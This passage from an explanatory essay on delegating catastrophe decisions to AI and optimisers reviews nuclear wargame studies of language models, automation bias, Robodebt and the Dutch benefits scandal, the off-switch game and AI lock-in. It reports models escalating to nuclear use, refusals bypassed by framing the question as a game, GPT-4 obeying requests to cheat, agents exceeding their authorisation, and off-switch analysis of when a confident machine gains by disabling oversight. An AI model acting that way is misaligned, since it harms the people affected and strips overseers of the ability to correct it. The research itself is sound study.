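where *B* is the benefit of averting each disaster in the set and *K* is the cost, both measured by their effect on welfare. The benefits add up, but the costs multiply. Take a first disaster with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others with a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25 each. Averting only the first scores 1.33, which beats averting only one of the others. Averting all three scores 1.37. The best choice is to avert the second and third and leave the first, which scores 1.41. A government that dealt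 with the most worthwhile project first and then continued down the list would never find this answer.

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven hazards, using figures they call rough. Under the rule, a society with moderate aversion to risk should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With higher aversion, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The simple rule of averting every hazard that is worth the cost of averting does work under one common assumption about how people value consumption, and for projects that are small both individually and together.

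This is a good argument for using an optimiser, at least as an adviser. Seven hazards have 128 combinations and fifty have about a quadrillion, far too many for separate agencies to compare. But somebody would still have to choose the degree of risk aversion, which Martin and Pindyck regard as a decision for policymakers. The program would also need probabilities, which are largely subjective for terrorism and new viruses. Their model also works only if the tails are not too fat, so it doesn't solve Weitzman's problem.

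### Bounds, worst cases and caution

Designers could limit how much any outcome counts. A bounded objective prevents infinite expected losses and stops huge possible gains from dominating every decision, but it gives too little weight to losses beyond the bound. Suppose a program counts no more than 1 billion deaths, and must choose between an action that kills 1 billion people for certain and one with an even chance of killing nobody or all 8 billion. It counts the second as 500 million expected deaths, so it chooses that action and risks extinction. A bound also doesn't protect values that the objective leaves out.

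Limiting the search addresses omissions more directly. Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, the quantiliser, picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions a trusted decider might take. This makes any action at most ten times as likely as it would be if that decider chose. If officials would order permanent confinement once in a million decisions, the program would order it at most once in 100,000. However, the program usually misses the best action, and its safety depends on the officials it imitates.

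A worst-case rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, so it avoids the problems of the missing prior and the tiny chances. But it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. In the pandemic example, it might choose permanent confinement again, because the worst outcome of leaving people free is a plague that kills nearly everyone. If the designers also include the worst that confinement could do, every option may end in catastrophe, and the rule can't choose between them. For Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system, the worst-case rule was to switch it off.

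Ben-Haim suggests a more moderate form of caution, which is to decide what result would be good enough and pick the option that can tolerate the largest errors while still achieving it. In the simplest version, this tolerance is

$$\frac{\text{estimated value} - \text{required value}}{\text{scale of the error}}.$$

Suppose one programme has an estimated value of 10 and an error scale of 4, and another has a value of 7 and an error scale of 1. If the government needs at least 5, their tolerances are 1.25 and 2, so the second is safer. If it needs at least 6.5, they are about 0.9 and 0.5, so the first is safer. The rule requires no prior, but the answer depends on the minimum the government will accept, and a higher minimum always leaves less room for error.

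Caution can also bring back the neglect that delegation was meant to correct. The Bayesian correction shrinks uncertain estimates most, and estimates for engineered pandemics are much more uncertain than those for floods. If the prior is that most programmes achieve little, money will go to familiar hazards with long records. A designer can offset this with a more generous prior for new dangers, but must then judge how seriously to take those dangers, which the optimiser was meant to determine.

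These difficulties are mildest when a program makes many similar choices, soon sees the results and can choose only from a fixed list. Placing fifty virus-testing stations is an example. Officials could measure within months how many infections each station detects, use the results as a prior and move the stations that perform badly. A program that can only choose locations also can't confine people to their homes.

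## Language models as deciders in simulated crises

An optimiser needs an objective it can calculate, whereas a language model can take instructions in ordinary words and weigh considerations that nobody listed. It might therefore seem to avoid the problem of the incomplete objective. It is hard to test whether a model would decide well in a catastrophe, because real cases are rare and no government would let a model manage one as an experiment. Researchers have instead asked language models to lead or advise countries in simulated crises.

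In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early warning based on wargames played by language models. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and a few of the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. Several studies have since tested newer models on nuclear decisions.

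### Twenty-one games between nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more than five times as many warheads, while the other had a much larger army.

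On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Territory shifted towards whichever side acted more aggressively, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Any nuclear threat or strike also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

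In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. This may be a slight overcount, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike. A model that only made the threat would therefore count as having used a weapon. Claude reached this level in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

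All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never went further.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. Their most accommodating action was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne calls this pattern "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules explain part of it, because a side that conceded would lose territory and the scoring didn't reward keeping the peace, although a symbolic gesture would have put a side at almost no disadvantage.

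GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate further and win more often when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Its most extreme action in the open-ended games was typically to move nuclear weapons forward, while in the deadline games it typically went at least as far as threatening the enemy's cities. In one deadline game, it was behind on the last turn, chose a nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won.

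If deadlines made no difference, a split in wins at least this lopsided would happen about 6 per cent of the time, by a standard exact test. The jump in escalation is more convincing, but the deadline may not be the only cause, because the deadline games also used more alarming stories. In one, the leaders were told that hesitating meant annihilation, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that his design can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

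The models also handled accidents badly. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and although the instructions prompted models to consider telling the other side, none did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. By contrast, the officers who dealt with NORAD's false alarms checked for a malfunction.

In one scenario, which resembled a false alarm, each leader received intelligence that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours. In one game, Claude noted that confidence in this intelligence was only moderate and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini chose all-out war in this scenario.

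### Nuclear policy as multiple choice

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of long games. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. About half were nuclear crises, and the rest concerned arms control, other countries' nuclear programmes and whether to build a bomb. The researchers varied the country and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times.

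In the simulated crises, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM.

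A model's restraint in a crisis didn't predict its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models in the crises but rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99 per cent of cases.

Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, with the options in random order. It gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government that asked only once could therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat partly by chance.

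The models' recommendations also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate less, by at most 8 percentage points.

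### The same crisis in Japanese

The language of a prompt should matter even less than its wording, since a translation describes the same crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested this with nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource, choosing a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch a nuclear strike). The first nine rounds were fixed in advance, and Alpha had already armed its nuclear weapons. Its rival had none, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation.

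Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or winning, and ran each combination 30 times. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which each launched, with the English results before the Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Alpha level | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
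| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 / 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 97 |

The other four models launched in most runs whatever the language. Using Japanese reduced launches only for models that sometimes did not launch in English, and using other languages could increase them. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in 53 per cent of English runs but in every French and Portuguese run.

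The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the winning scenario, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it to do all its analysis in a particular language. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Without the instruction, it had launched in 40 per cent of runs with the English prompt, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

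The prompt didn't mention civilians or morality, but Claude often did, especially in Japanese and French. In the original English runs of the winning scenario, it launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the other 17. This doesn't show that moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model produced the reasoning and the decision together. Claude Opus translated the prompts, which could have introduced subtle differences, but translation can't explain the drop from 93 to 37 per cent because the scenario was in English both times.

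### One model, three different records

All three studies included GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its crisis answers, but it launched them in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game. In every deadline game in Payne's study, it reached the level he counts as nuclear use, but it rarely did so in the open-ended games.

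The set-ups probably explain much of this difference. In Touchent's prompt, the model's leaders expected it to win, and it had a weapon that guaranteed victory. The benchmark's questions were about what a real country should do, and its scenarios had no score to win. Neither result shows how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government.

Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates therefore may not carry over to a decision presented as real. The refusals are also a weak safeguard, because calling the decision a game can remove them.

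Language models have also learned from decades of writing about nuclear strategy, some of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne based his two countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with a young, Harvard-educated president facing an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. A model might recognise the story and act as its character would. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently in the same roles, and that each kept its own style when it switched sides. This is good evidence that the story didn't determine the results, but it doesn't show that the models would behave the same way in a real crisis.

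### Would people do better?

None of these three studies included human players. Payne points out that the models used nuclear weapons far more readily than real leaders, who have not used them in war since 1945. But real leaders know that a launch will kill people, while someone playing a game can treat it as a winning move.

People can also be aggressive when the stakes are hypothetical. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack on Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers. Survey respondents are not trained officials, but the result suggests that human players might also use nuclear weapons quite often in Payne's games.

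The closest comparison between language models and national security experts is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which used a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but the study's own wording, quoted by Touchent, is that their responses "can be more aggressive" and depend significantly on changes to the scenario. The game had no nuclear options and the models are now old, so the study can't show whether today's models are more willing than experts to use nuclear weapons. Researchers could find out more by having experienced officials play Payne's games under the same rules.

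### From a simulation to a real delegation

These studies are best at finding failures. If a model's advice changes with the language or the deadline, a principal knows that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. But a model that passes every test may still fail in a situation nobody tried. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, but that result comes from repeated runs of only 76 basic crisis scenarios.

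Jensen and colleagues warn that a real system may behave differently from the model alone, because it would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model is more likely to advise on such a decision than to make it. None of these studies tested how officials would respond to that advice.

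In all three studies, the model could only choose actions from a list, and its choices had no effect outside the simulation. An AI agent with real tools can take actions that nobody listed for it. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that some of their AI agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

### Ten copies of one reviewer

A principal might try to catch a model's mistakes by having several others check its work. Suppose ten reviewers each miss 10 per cent of dangers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same danger is

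$$0.1^{10} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

If ten reviewers each miss 1 danger in 10 and err independently, the chance that all ten miss a given danger is 1 in 10 billion. If they are copies of one model and always err together, the chance is 1 in 10, so nine of the ten add nothing. If they behave like copies in just 1 per cent of cases and err independently in the rest, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, and adding ninety more reviewers of the same kind would barely reduce it.

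*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses. It also describes "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking independently. Keeping agents from seeing each other's answers might reduce conformity bias, but it can't remove weaknesses they already share.

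The benchmark showed that copies of a model don't always agree, so taking a vote can remove some randomness. But it also strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs, a majority vote among five copies would have launched about 32 per cent of the time. When it launched in 93 per cent, the vote would have raised that to 99.7 per cent. Requiring all five to agree before launching would have reduced the launch rate to 1 per cent in the first case and 70 per cent in the second.

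Using models from different companies should help more. In the benchmark's crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. But models from different companies can still make the same choice. In Touchent's winning scenario, where a launch was unnecessary, models from five companies each launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language, so as reviewers they would often have approved one another's launches.

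A principal could measure how much two models' errors overlap by giving both the same 1,000 cases with known dangers. If each misses 100 and their errors are independent, they should have about 10 misses in common. If they have 60 in common, the second model catches only 40 of the cases the first one missed. This works well for fraud or software faults, where there are plenty of past cases. For catastrophes, someone would have to invent most of the cases, and could include only the dangers they had thought of.

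## Human override and the power to revoke

A principal that doesn't trust one model to check another can give a person the final say and also keep the power to revoke the whole delegation. Either power can exist formally without giving anyone control in practice.

### Why the final say may not be control

Automation bias can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

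The radiologists were free to reject any suggestion. The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, not with no advice, so it can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A real system would also be wrong less often, but people would probably trust it more.

People can also reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on a set of cases, while doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. Training may not stop people from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of doctors trained in AI, and according to Sánchez, wrong advice still misled them.

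People who rely on a machine may also lose the skill needed to take over from it. In one study, after doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies, the share of their unassisted examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study only compared results before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed to the fall, and Sánchez considers the evidence on lost skill preliminary.

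In an emergency, a person may have to take over within seconds. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots about four minutes to respond. The two junior pilots had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died.

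Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system causes an accident, the nearest person often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

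Overriding a machine can also cause an accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. They thought the reactor had too much water because the control room had no direct indicator of the level.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official rubber-stamp the output. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. Green found that most research contradicts the assumption that people can provide such oversight. Police in London, for example, judged facial-recognition matches correct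 three times as often as they really were. American judges do override algorithms that assess defendants, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released.

In Green's view, these policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe. Before using a system, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval under his proposal. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, also wants earlier control, because designers have already chosen what the system optimises by the time an official reviews its output. An agency could collect the evidence Green asks for on frequent decisions such as bail, but for catastrophes it would have to rely on drills and simulations.

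People sometimes overrule machines correctly. Petrov and the NORAD officers did so with false missile warnings, but they could check those warnings against other sensors.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

In 2015 Australia began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only annual figures, so the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

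Officials had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and often asked employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes years later. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the later Royal Commission that the new process dropped checks that used to catch obvious errors. She had raised this with the head of her department in 2017.

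In a commentary on governments' use of AI, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say the scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion. Mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and in 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that several debts based on averaging were unlawful. The government didn't appeal, the tribunal didn't publish the rulings, and the scheme continued. Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, when it was about to lose in court. Carney could override individual debts, but only the ministers and senior officials who had counted on the savings could revoke the scheme.

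In the Netherlands, officials made more of the decision themselves, but this didn't protect families. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials examined the applications with the highest risk scores, but the system gave them no reasons for the scores (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). The model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials also investigated all the clients of some childcare agencies as suspected fraudsters. The courts upheld a strict reading of the law, under which a family that had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit.

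Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system wrongly accused about 35,000 families in 2021. The date seems to be wrong, since most of the accusations came years earlier. Officials and judges, rather than the system, turned suspicions into debts. A parliamentary committee concluded in its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

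More than 2,000 children from the affected families went into state care. Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones in 2022 and did not find that the scandal had made removals more likely, although many accounts blame it for them.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in March 2017 that it had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August. The highest administrative court abandoned the strict reading of the law in October 2019, and the government resigned in January 2021. In both countries, people inside the system recognised the problem years before anyone with the power to stop it acted.

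### When nobody can undo the harm

Australia could refund the money it had taken, but it could not bring back the people who had died. For a decision with irreversible effects, such as releasing an engineered organism, an override is useful only before the system acts.

Suppose a system makes an irreversible mistake in 1 of every 100 decisions, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of these mistakes. One decision in 500 then does permanent harm. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one such harm is about 86 per cent. Even with a good reviewer, therefore, the principal has to limit how many such decisions the system can make.

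One sensible rule lets any one reviewer stop an irreversible action but requires several people to approve it. But delay can also cause irreversible harm. If infections double every three days, a nine-day review of a quarantine order lets the outbreak grow eightfold. For an evacuation or a quarantine, it may be better to let the system act first and let officials cancel the order afterwards.

### How delegation can make the principal less honest

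Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some reported ten rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them. The results were similar whether participants had to delegate or could choose.

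| How the participant reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vaguer instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the lie. Participants who wrote rules had to tell the machine to report a six when the die showed a one, while those with the dial only had to set it to favour profit.

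The figures for different methods aren't perfectly comparable. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time. But at least a third of those who cheated with the dial chose the most dishonest setting, about twice the share expected from random choice. The main findings also held when the researchers measured how much people overstated their rolls.

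In the experiments reported in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, about 75 per cent of participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for honest reports. They were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask people. But GPT-4 obeyed 93 per cent of requests for full cheating, while human agents obeyed only 42 per cent, even though they earned a bonus for obeying. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced this compliance most. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

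Stakes of a few cents are a poor stand-in for the interests involved in a catastrophe, and governments usually have to give instructions more publicly. Still, a minister who would never sign an order to ignore leaks at a virus laboratory might approve a program that gives more weight to economic growth. This is a reason to prefer fixed rules to optimisers, because the principal has to state what it wants when it sets a rule.

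### A commitment that people can cancel

A principal can respond to a bad delegate by revoking its authority, so a delegation is safe only if it is easy to revoke. But a delegation that is easy to revoke does not commit the principal to it.

One compromise is to allow cancellation only after a delay. Suppose a program closes any virus laboratory that has a leak, and ministers are under pressure to reopen it for three months after each closure. If they must give six months' notice to cancel the rule, the pressure will usually pass before the cancellation takes effect. If the program malfunctions and closes laboratories by mistake, at a cost of $10 million a month, the closures will cost $60 million during the notice period. That may be an acceptable price for a credible rule. No such delay is acceptable for a program that could launch missiles, because it could do its worst damage within minutes.

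A refinement would allow the system to be suspended immediately for a technical fault but require notice before any other suspension. Ministers would then be tempted to call unwelcome decisions faults, so someone else would have to certify the fault. Similarly, many countries allow judges to be removed for misconduct but not for unpopular rulings.

A supermajority requirement prevents a narrow majority from abandoning the plan over a temporary setback, but it also protects a system that has gone wrong. If revocation needs 67 of 100 votes, a company that profits from the system has to persuade only 34 legislators to keep it. The legislature could require a supermajority to loosen the system's safeguards and a simple majority to tighten them. But it isn't always clear which change is safer. For example, shutting a laboratory prevents leaks but may delay a vaccine.

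An expiry date ends the delegation unless the principal renews it. This avoids a blocking minority, but it lets opponents end a useful system by doing nothing. Renewal can also become routine. The US Congress let its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse after ten years, but it repeatedly extended temporary surveillance powers passed after the attacks of September 2001.

With staged authority, the system begins as an adviser, then makes small decisions and gains more power as its record improves. This limits the damage from early mistakes. But a good record on small decisions gives little evidence about rare failures, and a system with a hidden loyalty might behave well until it had enough power. Staging therefore works best if the final stage still limits what the system can do.

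These compromises work reasonably well for a budget formula, where a mistake costs money and the legislature can correct it later. They work badly when the temptation to override the system lasts for years or a malfunction does its damage at once, and the principal then has to choose between commitment and safety.

### The off-switch problem

So far, revocation has depended only on people. An AI agent might also interfere with it, even without any instinct for self-preservation, because a system that is switched off can't achieve its objective.

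*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would gain by letting a person switch it off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −15 otherwise. A reviewer can tell which it is but makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper.) The machine's expected results are

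$$\text{acting alone: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 15 = 0$$

$$\text{deferring: } 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 15 = 3.6$$

Deferring is better when the machine is less than about 86 per cent confident that the action is good, because the reviewer stops most of the bad actions. Above that level, acting alone is better. At 95 per cent confidence, for example, acting alone is worth 8.75 and deferring is worth 7.45, because most of the actions the reviewer blocks are good.

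Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never gains by disabling its off switch if the person overseeing it never makes mistakes. A machine that is certain of its judgement does gain by disabling the switch if the person can make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also warns about overconfident machines, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that a machine facing an imperfect human will leave the switch alone only if the machine is uncertain.

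The machine may be overconfident. If the action's true chance of being good is 60 per cent but the machine puts it at 95, it will act without review and give up 3.6 points on average. Review would have helped most in these cases.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that uncertain would be useless. The model also assumes that the machine can learn what people want only from the person at the switch. If the machine had another source of information, it might gain by disabling the switch first and learning more afterwards. The model calculates incentives, so it doesn't predict how a particular AI agent will behave.

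Larger stakes strengthen the case for caution. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000 instead of −15, then at 95 per cent confidence acting alone is worth −40.5 and deferring −2.4. Both are worse than doing nothing. Deferring still has a negative value because the reviewer lets through one bad action in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are more optimistic about reviewers because they assume people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake.

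The problem is particularly awkward when a government delegates in order to bind itself. It does so because it expects to give in to temptation later, and that expectation of poor judgement also gives the machine a reason to resist correction. If the machine therefore assigns a 40 per cent chance to the reviewer being wrong, it gains by acting alone whenever its confidence is above about 69 per cent.

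### How a delegation becomes permanent

Dependence on an automated system can be enough to cause lock-in, even if the system doesn't resist being revoked. Suppose a health ministry lets a program manage epidemics and stops replacing the staff who used to do it. If 10 per cent of them leave each year, about 35 per cent remain after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty. The ministry could still revoke the program's authority, but an epidemic might be worse without it. An expiry date would not help, because the legislature would have to renew that authority.

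In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen to whole societies. States and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI replaced people in most of these roles, a government could ignore its citizens more easily. Companies and countries could take each step voluntarily, since those that refused to use AI might fall behind their competitors. The changes could also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protected people.

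This argument depends on competition being too strong for people to coordinate against it. People might also use AI advisers to notice the problem and organise a response. That would be much easier while they still had economic power.

A principal can reduce its dependence on the system by practising without it. The Straits Times notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time. A health ministry could switch its program off for a week each year and let its staff take over. The exercise would cost money and might reduce accuracy, but it would show whether the ministry could revoke the delegation in practice.

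Deliberate lock-in could last much longer. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for millions of years or more. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want something else. Software can be copied exactly, and a system could check the copies against one another and replace any that were damaged. If each of three copies has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corruption each year, the chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 3 in a million, and adding more copies would make losing the majority even less likely.

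Finnveden and his co-authors don't claim that this will happen. It would require AI systems that reliably pursued the chosen goals and an institution powerful enough to defeat its rivals. But it would be a bad way to remove the tension between commitment and revocation, because a mistake in the goals would last as long as the goals themselves.

Defenders of delegation can reply that human institutions entrench themselves too. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish certain basic principles, including democracy. The US Civil Aeronautics Board kept new major airlines out of the market for four decades. This reply is convincing for a simple formula, since a legislature can repeal a formula at least as easily as it can abolish an agency. It is weaker for a system that can enforce its own goals. The airline rules lasted only as long as people were willing to enforce them,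 and Congress voted to phase them out in 1978.

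## Whether better decisions would justify the transfer of authority

A system that enforced its own goals would be dangerous if those goals were wrong. Some writers have proposed building one anyway, or giving governments comparable powers, because they expect the alternative to be worse. Even if such a system would make better decisions about catastrophes than elected governments do, it might still lack the right to make them.

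### The AI Nanny and the vulnerable world

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build far more intelligent AI safely. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considered a version that would hold back such AI forever.

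His argument has five premises. Halting technological progress is not practical. Small groups will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources. People will become less able to monitor what others are building. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that was reliably good for humanity. Finally, a permanent or very long ban on new technologies would be undesirable.

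The Nanny would leave people fairly little control. Its designers would fix its goals in advance and make it strongly averse to changing them. It would avoid any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

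The rule about majorities gives people less say than a vote would, because the Nanny itself would predict what they would oppose. If a "strong majority" means two-thirds, the Nanny could also do things that 60 per cent of people opposed. Goertzel considers the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw after the system had started, too late to undo it, and his entire answer is "Oops." He admits that the idea of a Nanny is odious, but says the same of government, which he considers necessary.

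Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute the fourth premise. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, they suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a more powerful AI safe. If so, people would have to solve most of these problems before they could build a safe Nanny, even though the Nanny is meant to give them time to solve them.

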